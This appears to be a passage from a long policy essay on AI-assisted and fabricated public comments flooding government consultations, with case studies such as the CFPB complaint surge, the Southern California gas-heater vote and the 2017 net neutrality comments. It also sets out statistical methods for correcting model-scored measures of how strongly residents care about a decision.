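The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit reporting agencies, has become a standard example of AI-assisted writing overwhelming a public body. Сизов (2026), in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, reports that complaints rose fivefold between 2022 and 2025. Official figures confirm the rise. The 2022 count is from the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2023), and the other counts are from the 2026 report.

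| Year | Complaints |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2022 | about 1,287,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

Complaints rose 5.2-fold from 2022 to 2025, but the cause is much less certain than the size of the increase. They had already more than tripled between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect. Credit reporting made up 88% of the 2025 total and almost all of the growth. A chatbot can write a mortgage complaint just as easily, so something specific to credit reports must also matter.

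The CFPB says the increases coincide with language models and AI agents, which it says help "bad actors" send duplicate and spurious complaints. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints, or 8% of those they received, as suspected fraud. But one credit reporting agency made more than 90% of these returns, so the figure mostly reflects one company's judgement of complaints against itself. Companies also reported correcting data or giving other non-monetary relief in 40% of credit reporting cases, so it seems unlikely that nearly all the complaints were spurious.

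Others explain the rise in complaints differently. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, attributes it to real mistakes in credit reports. Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, reports that the CFPB blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* describes a TikTok scam that urged people to claim money from a fictitious settlement with the payment service Zelle. The scam produced roughly 15,000 complaints in two months, far too few to explain a rise of millions.

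None of these figures measures exaggeration. A person can accurately describe a problem that they once wouldn't have bothered to complain about. Outsiders could compare complaint texts over time to see whether the wording has become stronger, but this will get harder. In August 2026 the agency said it would stop publishing the texts because they give only one side (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*).

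### People who can finally make their case

A surge of AI-assisted writing may also come from people who always had good reason to complain but found the process too difficult. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where officials or reputable outside sources linked a surge in requests to AI. Most involved ordinary users acting in good faith. In 90% of the cases the requests became longer or more complex, and some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. The study doesn't establish that AI caused the surges, and it includes only cases where somebody had publicly blamed AI.

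In 2026, the City of Sydney received 3,682 submissions after a go-kart track's lease came under threat. The previous record for a development application was 800. *Building the Canals Before the Flood*, a post by RadicalxChange, a group that campaigns for new forms of democracy, says that AI helped the track's supporters write the submissions, which totalled 345,000 words, or about 94 each. The supporters were a real community responding to an appeal from the operators. But the length and polish of the submissions don't show how many supporters would have been heartbroken to lose the track and how many were doing a favour for a place they had once enjoyed.

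The same tools could help the nurse. A chatbot could ask what she would do without the bus and use her answer to explain clearly that she would lose her job. But it could also call the cut "devastating" when she would only have called it a nuisance. She may not notice, or may assume that officials expect such language. Her score would then be exaggerated even though she never meant to mislead anyone.

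To exaggerate deliberately, a resident has to know that wording affects how much weight their views get, and roughly which wording works. Campaign organisers, consultants and people who have taken part in earlier consultations are more likely to know this than someone writing for the first time. Firms that file claims for a share of the proceeds have a financial reason to find out, and Schmitz and colleagues note that the most capable AI agents cost money. People who dislike making a fuss may lose out even if they know which wording works. Free chatbots could narrow the gap, since anyone can ask for a more forceful draft. But if everyone does so, forceful wording will no longer distinguish people who care from people who don't.

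### What the remedies cost, and whom

With a fixed budget of points, a resident who exaggerates on one issue has fewer points for the others, but can still gain by exaggerating. Suppose two residents disagree about the bus and the park, and their honest scores would both be 6 points for the bus and 4 for the park. One follows council politics, knows his side will win on the park anyway, and puts all ten points on the bus. The other divides her points honestly and is outweighed on the bus by 10 to 6.

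Quadratic voting, in which the credits needed rise with the square of the number of votes, reduces the advantage of exaggerating. A strategist who spends all 100 credits on the bus gets 10 votes, while an honest resident who spends 60 gets about 7.7. The survey experiment by Cavaillé and colleagues didn't test how well the method withstands strategic voting, because its respondents weren't deciding anything. Any fixed budget is hardest on people who have a lot at stake in several issues. A disabled resident who depends on the bus, the library and a safe crossing must split her budget three ways, while a neighbour with one complaint can spend his whole budget on it.

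Small obstacles, such as a fee or a longer form, discourage people who hardly care, but only if they burden everyone about equally. Suppose residents rate how much they care about an issue and how much trouble a form is on the same scale, and write only when they care more. If the form rates 2 for the retired neighbour and 7 for the nurse, he will write about an issue he rates at 3, but she won't write about one she rates at 6. Schmitz and colleagues warn that such friction disproportionately deters poorer people and those with weaker digital skills. It may not stop determined abusers, and some obstacles will become less effective as AI agents learn to get past them.

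Governments use friction anyway because they can introduce it quickly, and they had used it in 14 of the 84 cases. In February 2026, the CFPB added warning notices telling people to dispute credit reporting errors with the reporting agency first. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFPB Takes Steps to Reduce the Number of People Who Seek Help* (2026), people must also agree to "onerous and legally dubious" statements about their eligibility. A credit repair firm can click through these steps repeatedly, while someone unsure of their rights might give up.

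A partial lottery can reduce the gain from exaggerating without demanding more effort. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) cites the British Academy, which chooses partly at random among applications that score above a cutoff. A council with time to hear 20 residents in person could likewise choose partly at random among those who score above a cutoff. Someone who already clears it at 8 would gain nothing by sounding like a 10, though someone at 5 would still have a reason to exaggerate to reach it. However, people with the strongest cases might lose the draw to people with much weaker ones.

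RadicalxChange proposes looking at how many different groups support a position, so that ten thousand identical letters count as one view. This removes most of the reward for volume and forceful wording, if the groups consist of real people. However, it favors positions with broad support, so it may underrate a service like a night bus, which can matter enormously to night workers and to nobody else.

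A council could also ask how much the outcome matters and promise that the answer won't affect the respondent's weight. People would then have less reason to exaggerate, provided they believe the promise. Residents who distrust the council may skip the question or inflate their answers. The promise also limits what the council can do with the answers. If it uses them to raise the scores of night workers as a group, night workers have a collective reason to exaggerate, even though each person's answer makes little difference. An honest promise would be that the answers will help check the system but won't change the current decision. This gives the nurse little reason to use part of her break to answer, since doing so can't save her bus.

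## Fabricated comments and borrowed identities

A resident who exaggerates is still a real person with a view on the night bus. An organised campaign also involves real views, because a group finds people who agree with it and helps them write in, which is ordinary politics. Other messages may not represent anyone's view. Some use a borrowed identity, the name of a real resident who never agreed to send the message, and others are sent in the name of a person who doesn't exist.

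Whether AI wrote a comment is a separate question from whether the comment is fake, though people often call all of these comments "fake" or "AI-generated". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, describes a British service called Objector that uses AI to write planning objections for residents who do object. People can also forge letters without AI, using only a word processor.

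### The vote on gas heaters in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board considered two rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. The rules would have set a target for heat pumps of 30% of sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and added fees on gas appliances. The agency estimated that they would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board rejected them 7 to 5.

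Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, though most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. According to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, public records showed that the emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired the company. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign.

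The agency's staff became suspicious of the emails because one thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written, and several came from the same CiviClick address under different names. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff then contacted 172 of the apparent senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it.

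Three disowned messages out of five replies are very weak evidence about the other 20,000. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of disowned messages would run from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't, because 167 people never answered. The share of false messages among the 172 could be anywhere from under 2%, if all of those people sent their messages, to 99%, if none did. People whose names had been misused might be keener to reply, or the agency might have had the wrong address for them. Some people who disowned a message may also have clicked "send" on a campaign page and forgotten. The agency said it could not reach a definitive conclusion, which seems right.

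Klink and Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, had described the campaign proudly in a sponsored Campaigns & Elections article, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Klink said the goal was "real emails from real voters". Clevinger said the company had approached more than half a million people in the region, or roughly 25 people approached for every message. When the agency amended the rules halfway through, the campaign started again and produced three times as many emails as before. Klink later told the *Los Angeles Times* that CiviClick had informed residents about the cost of the rules and made it easy for them to write to the board.

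Clevinger has since denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. Nobody has publicly shown how the messages were written.

Later accounts have nevertheless exaggerated the claims. The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) refers to "more than 20,000 AI-generated comments". A coalition of local governments told state legislators that "many" people had disowned their messages when the agency checked. The evidence shows that one platform delivered more than 20,000 messages and that three people disowned theirs.

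It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that they almost certainly influenced it, and a single member switching sides would have produced a tie. But the board was also under other pressure. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air*, whose writer watched the hearing online, says that the speakers, who came from both sides, all seemed real. Many board members cited concerned citizens when explaining their votes, and one said that constituents were "ready to run him out of town", though he may have been referring to the emails or to people he had met.

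In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and a similar one in the San Francisco Bay Area. That month, Takemura reported that no formal investigation had begun. No outcome seems to have become public since.

The evidence of borrowed identities is firmer in the Bay Area. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* cites a *San Francisco Chronicle* investigation that found at least ten people whose names appeared on emails they had not agreed to send. The emails went through Speak4, another platform with AI features, on behalf of a coalition organised by the Bay Area Council, a business group. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports at least 85 letters that local people had not written or sent themselves.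 The ten cases are stronger evidence of forgery, because people may have given permission for letters they did not write or send. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the quarter when it campaigned against the rules, and the council did not say what the money was for.

### Net neutrality in 2017

People fabricated comments on a much larger scale before modern chatbots existed. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. A later report by New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

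About 8.5 million comments came from a repeal campaign funded by the broadband industry. Marketing companies used free offers to draw people to websites, then submitted comments using their identities, according to a statement by James quoted by WBFO (2021). A single college student in California apparently submitted another 7.7 million comments supporting the rules, using made-up names.

The industry group behind the repeal campaign spent $4.2 million on it, according to NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021). That is about 50 cents per comment. Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, and Insurance Journal (2023) reports that three more agreed to pay $615,000 two years later.

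The broadband companies themselves escaped penalties. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that investigators found no evidence that these companies knew directly about the fraud. A council may likewise trace a forged message to a contractor, whose client can say it paid for real supporters.

### Messages that no longer repeat

Mass campaigns used to be easy to spot because their messages repeated the same text, which is why Kim and colleagues could discard most of the comments they retrieved as near-duplicates. A language model can give every message its own opening, argument and anecdote, so a search for repeated text finds little. Clevinger boasted that CiviClick sent "personalized 1-to-1 messages" where most platforms send form letters. If his denial is true, the company did this without AI, but AI makes such messages cheaper to produce.

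If software grouped messages by meaning instead of wording and counted each group as one voice, it would undercount neighbours who make the same points because they all depend on the same bus. Removing duplicates also doesn't show whether people consented to the messages sent in their names, because a thousand people can knowingly sign the same letter.

Survey researchers face a related problem, since many pay strangers to answer questions online. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 34% of participants on a major crowdsourcing platform said they had used language models to answer open-ended questions. The AI-written answers were more alike than the human ones. The paper's own main finding is that signs of AI use appear across a person's full set of answers, as well as in single answers. A consultation usually has just one comment from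 each person, so a detector has much less evidence to use.

Other researchers are wary of relying on detectors. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) examined suspicious answers in two online surveys and concluded that a commercial detector could support human judgement but not replace it, because it gives only probabilities and its performance depends on the type of text. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) recommends combining several checks instead of relying on a detector or on attention checks (questions meant to catch careless respondents). These studies mostly concern people who let a model answer for them, so their results may not apply to one operator running thousands of coordinated accounts.

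Even a fairly good detector of AI-written text would wrongly flag many honest people's comments. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are fabricated, and a detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the genuine ones. It would flag 90 fabricated comments and 90 genuine ones, so half of the flagged comments would come from people who had done nothing wrong. These people would probably include many who used a chatbot because they have a disability or find written English difficult. The detector would also miss a forged letter that a person had typed.

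### Why intensity scores make fabrication more rewarding

Fabricated messages can distort a weighted total through their number and tone. In the earlier example, 60 residents want a cheaper timetable at strength 2, and 40 want to keep the night bus at strength 4. The table shows the effect of adding fabricated messages for the cheaper timetable.

| Fabricated messages | Cheaper timetable | Night bus | Result |
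|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 160 | Bus stays |
| 20 invented people, scored 2 | 160 | 160 | Tie |
| 5 invented people, scored 10 | 170 | 160 | Bus goes |
| 3 bus supporters' names borrowed, scored 10 | 150 | 148 | Bus goes |

Five invented people who sound desperate shift the estimate more than 20 who sound mildly concerned, so a faker can use emphatic wording instead of inventing more people. In a simple head count, each invented person would add one vote however upset they sounded.

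Borrowing names does even more damage if the system keeps only the latest message from each person, a common way to stop people from commenting twice. A forged email in the nurse's name would then replace her 4 for the bus with a 10 against it, a swing of 14 points, and she might never find out.

Asking the model to look for personal consequences doesn't solve the problem. "I can't get to work" is good evidence of a high stake when the nurse writes it, but anyone can make up a job and a commute. Fabricated comments can also do harm even if nobody adds them to a total. If officials read only the 500 comments with the highest scores, a batch of emphatic fake comments could push those of real residents off the list.

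### A ban on impersonation by AI

California responded with SB 1159, a law the governor signed in September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), it prohibits knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. It also excludes AI systems from the "persons" who have a right to take part under the state's open meetings and public records laws. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as the volume and frequency are consistent with ordinary participation. The nurse could therefore ask a chatbot for help with her letter.

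The ban depends on proving that somebody used AI, which nobody has done in the South Coast case. If Clevinger's denial is true, the ban would not have applied to his campaign even if some of the messages were forged, though other laws against impersonation might.

The law also lets agencies use tools that the state requires large AI developers to provide for identifying their systems' output. The committee said in June 2026 that these tools cover images, audio and video, so they probably would not help with an email. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They argued that officials have no clear way to tell who used AI and would have to question members of the public to find out, which could scare people away.

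### Identity checks

A council could ask for proof of identity before it counts a comment. This would stop most comments from invented people and make it harder to borrow real people's names, but it would not affect a campaign that recruits real supporters. The South Coast agency is considering a secure comment portal and human verification for every submission, according to Takemura and Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

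Strict identity checks exclude people who have no passport or driving licence, and people who have one but don't want to show it to the authorities. A tenant complaining about a council-owned building may fear the landlord, and a migrant may fear that the council will pass on the information. California's open-meetings law for local agencies currently lets people comment under an alias. Checks also take time, so they are harder for the nurse, who has one short break and a phone, than for the retired neighbour.

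Experts interviewed by Planning Magazine suggest lighter checks, such as asking for a postcode, or letting people stay anonymous to others once the organiser has validated them. A postcode is easy to provide, but it is weak protection because a company with a marketing database already has the postcodes that go with the names. Sending a confirmation code to an address the council already holds is stronger, because a forger can't supply a different address. This check would work for people who have no passport but would not reach those without a settled home.

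### One weight per verified person

Once a council knows who people are, it can cap everyone's weight at the same level, so a campaign gains nothing from having the same supporters write ten times. Tone still affects how much each person counts, unless the council also gives everyone the same budget of points or counts only stances.

The council will find it difficult to decide how to treat comments from people it can't verify. Ignoring them would silence people without identity documents, but counting them fully would admit forged comments again. One compromise is to read unverified comments for information but leave them out of the totals. If an anonymous writer says that the last bus leaves ten minutes before the hospital shift ends, the council can check the timetable without knowing who wrote. The totals would still not reflect how strongly that writer cares, which is a real loss for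 anyone who can't pass the check.

### Contacting a random sample of senders

The most direct test for borrowed identities is to ask some of the apparent senders whether they wrote their messages, which requires nothing from anyone else. The South Coast agency tried this, but its test failed because so few people replied. At that response rate, it would have had to contact about 3,440 people to get 100 answers, and those answers would still have come from an unusual minority.

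A council would learn more by choosing 150 senders at random and trying each several times by email, post and phone. It should sample each side of the dispute separately, because a fabricated campaign usually supports only one side. If a quarter of the sampled senders on one side disown their messages, the council can estimate how much to discount that side's total without deciding which of the remaining messages are false.

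A message should not be judged fake just because its named sender doesn't reply to a check. The nurse sleeps through daytime calls, and somebody who distrusts the council may ignore a letter asking whether they wrote to it. A frightened resident might disown a genuine message. If people like these are concentrated on one side, treating everyone who doesn't reply as fake would create a new bias against that group.

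### Inviting residents at random

Instead of relying on whoever writes in, the council could also draw names at random from a list of residents and ask those people what they want and how much it matters to them. Sending a flood of emails under 20,000 invented names wouldn't change who is chosen if none of those names is on the list. The council could also use the answers to help correct the scores given to everyone else's comments.

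The list leaves some people out. An electoral register omits many migrants, and an address list omits people who are homeless or staying on a friend's sofa. Among those invited, people who trust the council are more likely to open the envelope, and people with free evenings are more likely to accept. Paying participants, letting them answer at any hour and working through shelters or community groups would reduce these gaps, but each costs money.

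A random sample can also miss a small group with a great deal at stake. Suppose 40 people in a town of 20,000 depend on the night bus, and the council invites 200 residents at random. About two times in three, it would invite none of the 40. The council could draw extra names from the streets along the route, or from hospital staff who work nights, and then adjust the totals so that those residents don't count for more than their share of the town. But it has to know in advance which groups a decision might hurt, and it may learn this from the nurse's email.

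## Correcting the estimates with people who were asked directly

A council that invites residents at random and asks how much the night bus matters to them can use their answers to measure how wrong the model's scores are, and then correct for it:

1. Draw a random sample from everyone the decision affects, including people who haven't written in.
2. Ask each person for a short comment and a rating from 0 to 10 of how much the outcome matters to them.
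3. Have the model score these comments with the same prompt it uses for all the others, without seeing the ratings.
4. Subtract each person's score from their own rating, and average these gaps across the whole sample and within each group.
5. Add the average gap to the model's average for all the comments.

The sampled answers must not be used to train the model or choose the prompt. If the council tried ten prompts on the same 400 people and kept the one that best matched their answers, the model's accuracy for them would overstate its accuracy for everyone else.

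### The formula

Survey statisticians have long used a version of this correction, which they call the difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended it to medians and regressions, and showed how to calculate valid confidence intervals whatever model made the predictions. For an average, the formula is:

corrected mean = model's mean over all texts + mean of (self-report − model's score) in the sample

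Suppose the model's scores average 6.2 over 10,000 texts. Among 400 people who also rated themselves, the model's average is 5.8 and their own is 5.1. The mean gap is −0.7, so the corrected mean is 5.5. Its standard error is:

√(spread of the gaps² ÷ people asked + spread of the scores² ÷ texts)

If the gaps have a standard deviation of 2 and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is about 0.10. The 400 answers alone, with a standard deviation of 2.5, would have a standard error of 0.125. The council would need to ask about 610 people to match 0.10 without the model.

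The formula assumes that the 400 people and the 10,000 texts come from the same population, and here they almost certainly don't. If the 400 were a random sample of the writers, the model's average for them would usually be within 0.15 points of its average for all the texts, but it is 0.4 points lower. This gap would make sense if the council sampled from everyone affected, since people who write in unprompted probably care more.

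The two averages then describe different people. The 5.1 estimates how much everyone affected cares, and the model contributes nothing to it. The 5.5 estimates how much the people who wrote in care, but only if the model overrates their comments by the same 0.7 points as comments written on request. A council that wants to know how much the town cares should use the 5.1. If it wants to weigh the comments it received, it should also ask a random sample of their writers for ratings.

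Even with matching populations, the model helps only if its scores track the self-reports. The figures in the example imply a correlation of 0.6. If it were 0.24, as for arousal in the AI companion study, the standard error would be 0.13, slightly worse than ignoring the model. The solution is to multiply every score by a weight, λ, usually between 0 and 1:

corrected mean = λ × model's mean over all texts + mean of (self-report − λ × model's score)

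A λ of 0 ignores the model, and a λ of 1 gives the original formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that a suitable λ can guarantee an estimate at least as precise as one from the human answers alone. With the correlation of 0.24, the best λ is about 0.4, which lowers the standard error to 0.12. Tuning λ doesn't fix mismatched samples, though. In the first example, raising λ from 0 to 1 moves the answer from 5.1 to 5.5.

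### How well the correction works

Nobody seems to have tested this correction on intensity scores, but there are tests on text labels and simulated survey answers. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced a closely related method and tested it with language-model labels on 18 text classification tasks. The estimates had low bias, and their confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

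In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), Krsteski, Russo and colleagues had four small models, including GPT-4o mini, answer survey questions in place of Americans. The questions covered what people had eaten that day, whether they lived better than their parents had, and how well Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. The uncorrected averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on how the researchers prompted or trained the models. Correcting them with 100 human answers and a tuned λ reduced the error to between 3% and 5%.

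Most of that improvement came from the 100 people. The tuned λ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the estimates relied only lightly on the models. The models added as much precision as 1% to 7% more respondents would have. With λ fixed at 1, the errors were larger and the estimates were less precise than those based on the human answers alone.

Larger surveys show similarly modest gains. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, combined two American surveys with census-type data on more than three million people to estimate averages for 83 opinions and health measures. Using conventional statistical models trained on people's answers was equivalent to adding 7% to 12% more respondents, while using language models was equivalent to adding less than 3%, or fewer than 12 people for a council with 400 answers.

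The models in that study were given only demographic and economic facts about each person, and a comment about the bus should reveal more about how strongly its writer cares than age and income do. Even so, a council shouldn't count on needing far fewer interviews. The stronger reason to ask people directly is that their answers show how wrong the scores are.

A council with several questions also has to divide its interviews among them, a problem that *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) studies. The number of interviews needed to correct a model depends less on the size of its average error than on how much its errors vary from person to person. If a model scored everybody exactly three points too high, a handful of interviews would be enough to correct it. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) makes the same point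 about surveys that use digital twins. If the errors are spread three times as widely for the bus as for the park, a council that wants the smallest total error variance should put about 300 of its 400 interviews into the bus.

Councils that fine-tune a model need separate answers for training and correction. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers between the two, bias was lowest with 200 for training and 800 for correction.

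### One correction for everyone

Subtracting 0.7 from every score can correct the overall average but leave the estimates for a group far off. The table splits the 400 people from the example into day workers and night workers.

| | Share of sample | Own rating | Model's score | Score minus 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day workers | 80% | 5.05 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Night workers | 20% | 5.3 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
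| Everyone | 100% | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.1 |

The night workers care slightly more than the day workers, but the model estimates that they care much less. The single correction increases the error in the night workers' estimate from 1.5 to 2.2 points. It moves both groups' estimates by the same amount, so it can't narrow the false gap between them.

Krsteski and colleagues got a similar result when they applied one correction to estimates of calorie intake. The error fell for six of the seven groups they checked (from 13.9% to 8.7% for men, for example), but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

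The council could solve the problem in the example by correcting each group separately, subtracting 1.25 from the day workers' average and adding 1.5 to the night workers'. But the sample includes only 80 night workers, so their correction has a standard error of 0.22. Interviewing 200 people from each group instead would reduce this to 0.14. The standard error for the whole town, with the groups weighted by their true shares, would rise only from 0.10 to 0.12.

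The council has to choose which groups to check before it draws the sample. Dialect, language, schooling and working hours are obvious ways to define them. If the estimates come from digital twins, income, political views and religious attendance are candidates too. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a version of the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins were more accurate for people who were richer, better educated, politically moderate or moderate in their religious attendance.

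### What asking a sample cannot repair

Some groups are too small to sample well, such as the 40 people in a town of 20,000 who depend on the night bus. Even if the council found eight of them, the correction for this group would have a margin of error of at least 1.4 points. Merging them with a larger group would bring back the problem of a single correction.

The correction also doesn't account for people who neither write in nor answer the invitation. Wei and Zhu point out that it leaves any bias from nonresponse in place. If only the night workers with the easiest shifts answer, the corrected average will describe only them.

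The corrected figures also still reflect differences in how groups use the rating scale. Asking everyone to rate the same few imaginary cases would help show who tends to give higher ratings to the same case, but it would make the questionnaire longer.

The method corrects averages but leaves individual scores unreliable. Adding 1.5 to the nurse's score of 3.8 gives 5.3, which is right for the average night worker but far too low for her if she would have said 9. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) therefore checks whether simulated answers to a survey on COVID-19 misinformation have the right averages and the right relationships between answers, and whether each simulated person resembles the real one.

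However, a weighted total needs only averages, because each side's total is its number of people multiplied by their average score. In the earlier bus example, the model scored 40 supporters of the night bus at 2.4 instead of 4, which reversed the result. Adding 1.6 to that side's average would restore the right result without fixing anyone's individual score. But using people's own ratings this way would give both sides a reason to exaggerate.

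### Reweighting to match the population

If no random sample is available, a council can reweight the people it heard from. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If night workers are 20% of residents but 5% of the people who wrote in, each night worker who wrote in counts four times.

Reweighting assumes that the night workers who wrote resemble those who didn't. In the earlier example, the two groups were the same size and both truly averaged 4.2. But the writers averaged 5.6 among people with free evenings and 6.9 among night workers. The plain average of all the writers is 5.8. Reweighting the groups to equal shares raises it to 6.2, which is further from the true average of 4.2.

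Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, used the language of six million Twitter users to predict health and life satisfaction in American counties. They estimated each user's age, gender, income and education from their tweets, then reweighted the users to match the census. Standard reweighting methods did not improve the predictions and often made them less accurate, because the estimated traits varied too little and some groups had very few members. After they adjusted for both problems, the share of variation they could explain rose by 53% for life satisfaction and by an average of 18% across four outcomes.

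*Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (2019) found that reweighting on inferred traits significantly reduced errors. A council can avoid much of the difficulty by asking people their age and working hours instead of having a model guess them.

Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, applied a more elaborate method to the 2020 US presidential election. GPT-3.5 Turbo read ten tweets from each of 4,459 users and guessed their traits and their vote. A statistical model then estimated how each type of person would vote in each state and weighted the types by their numbers in the population. For every trait except education, GPT-3.5 Turbo's guesses agreed with those of human raters more often than chance would explain, though nobody knew the users' real traits. Some guesses were clearly skewed. In 1,000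 accounts, GPT-3.5 Turbo would put about 590 more people in the top income bracket than human raters would.

The state estimates still put the Republican margin only about 5 points too low on average, close to the 4-point error of FiveThirtyEight, a well-known forecaster. But the 90% intervals contained the true margin just 65% of the time. A larger sample of 30,154 users, many with fewer tweets to read, did worse. The margin was 9 points off, and because the intervals were narrower but the bias remained, they contained the true margin just 14% of the time.

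The method also depended on pollsters asking people directly. It used FiveThirtyEight's national figures to correct for Twitter's political slant, and no such figures exist for a local bus route.

For the 2024 election, *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) used GPT-4o to label 1,054 users of X (formerly Twitter) and correctly predicted the winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states plus Washington, DC). Repeating the 2020 winners would have got 45 right. Elections are a demanding test of stance, but they don't measure how strongly anyone cared.

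### Testing digital twins against real groups

*The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, proposes a standard test for models that stand in for groups of people. The model receives a group's demographic profile and its real answers to some survey questions, then predicts what share of the group will choose each answer to a new question. The tester compares the prediction with the real shares. In one example, the model receives answers from young American women in cities about how acceptable they find emotional bonds with pets and with fictional characters, then predicts their views on bonds with AI chatbots.

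CIP wants to know whether the predictions are accurate, whether more context improves them, and whether they are equally good for all groups. The survey questions come from its Global Dialogues, which ask thousands of people around the world about the future of AI. The announcement describes a pilot and reports no model scores.

A council could use the framework with importance ratings, although it wasn't designed for preference intensity. Checking the twins' predictions against the full spread of answers would reveal whether they are too moderate. If half a group rates the bus 1 out of 5 and the other half rates it 5, a model that predicts a 3 for everyone gets the average right but is wrong about the share of people who chose each rating. This test can't validate individual twins, because a model could predict those shares perfectly and still assign the nurse's 5 to somebody else.

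### Showing people their scores

The simplest way to correct an individual score is to show it to the person and let them change it. This needs no formula, and the person can add information that their comment left out. A score of "3.8" would mean little to the nurse, so the council should put it in words, such as "We recorded that this matters moderately to you", and let the nurse choose a different option with one tap.

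No study seems to have counted how many people change their intensity score when they see it. The nearest evidence comes from tools that answer for their users. On the deliberation platform Habermolt, few users had revised an opinion that their agent submitted. In an experiment with 88 people, *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested digital twins that answer for crowd workers while keeping the workers involved. The results suggest that the twins may reduce decision fatigue without lowering the quality of the answers. But people who find reviewing less tiring may also review less carefully.

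If few people change their scores, the scores may be accurate, or people may be busy, trusting or swayed by the number they were shown. A council can test these explanations by asking a random half of the residents to rate themselves before seeing the model's score. Suppose their ratings differ from the model's scores by two points on average, while the final ratings of people who saw the score first differ by only half a point. Most of the apparent agreement would then come from showing people the score.

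The people who change their scores aren't a random group either. The retired neighbour is more likely than the nurse to open the message, and anyone who expects their score to affect the decision has a reason to raise it. The council should therefore keep the original scores, record changes separately, and estimate the model's overall error from the random sample.

### What to publish

Outsiders can't judge a system from its final figure alone. Wei and Zhu suggest reporting the survey-only estimate beside the corrected one, so readers can see what the model added. The error figures apply only to one model and prompt, since Licht and colleagues found that different models give the same texts quite different scores. If the supplier updates the model, the council can rescore the same 400 comments and calculate a new correction without asking anyone again.

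For each decision, the council should publish:

- the question, the rating scale, the full prompt and the exact model version
- the number of people affected, invited, answering and writing in, by group
- the average self-report, the raw model score and the corrected score, with margins of error
- the signed error for each group, the number of people behind it, and a list of groups too small to check
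- the results of paired-text tests for dialect and length
- the aggregation rule, the result from stances alone, and the size of group bias that would reverse the decision
- the number of people who saw their scores, and how many raised or lowered them
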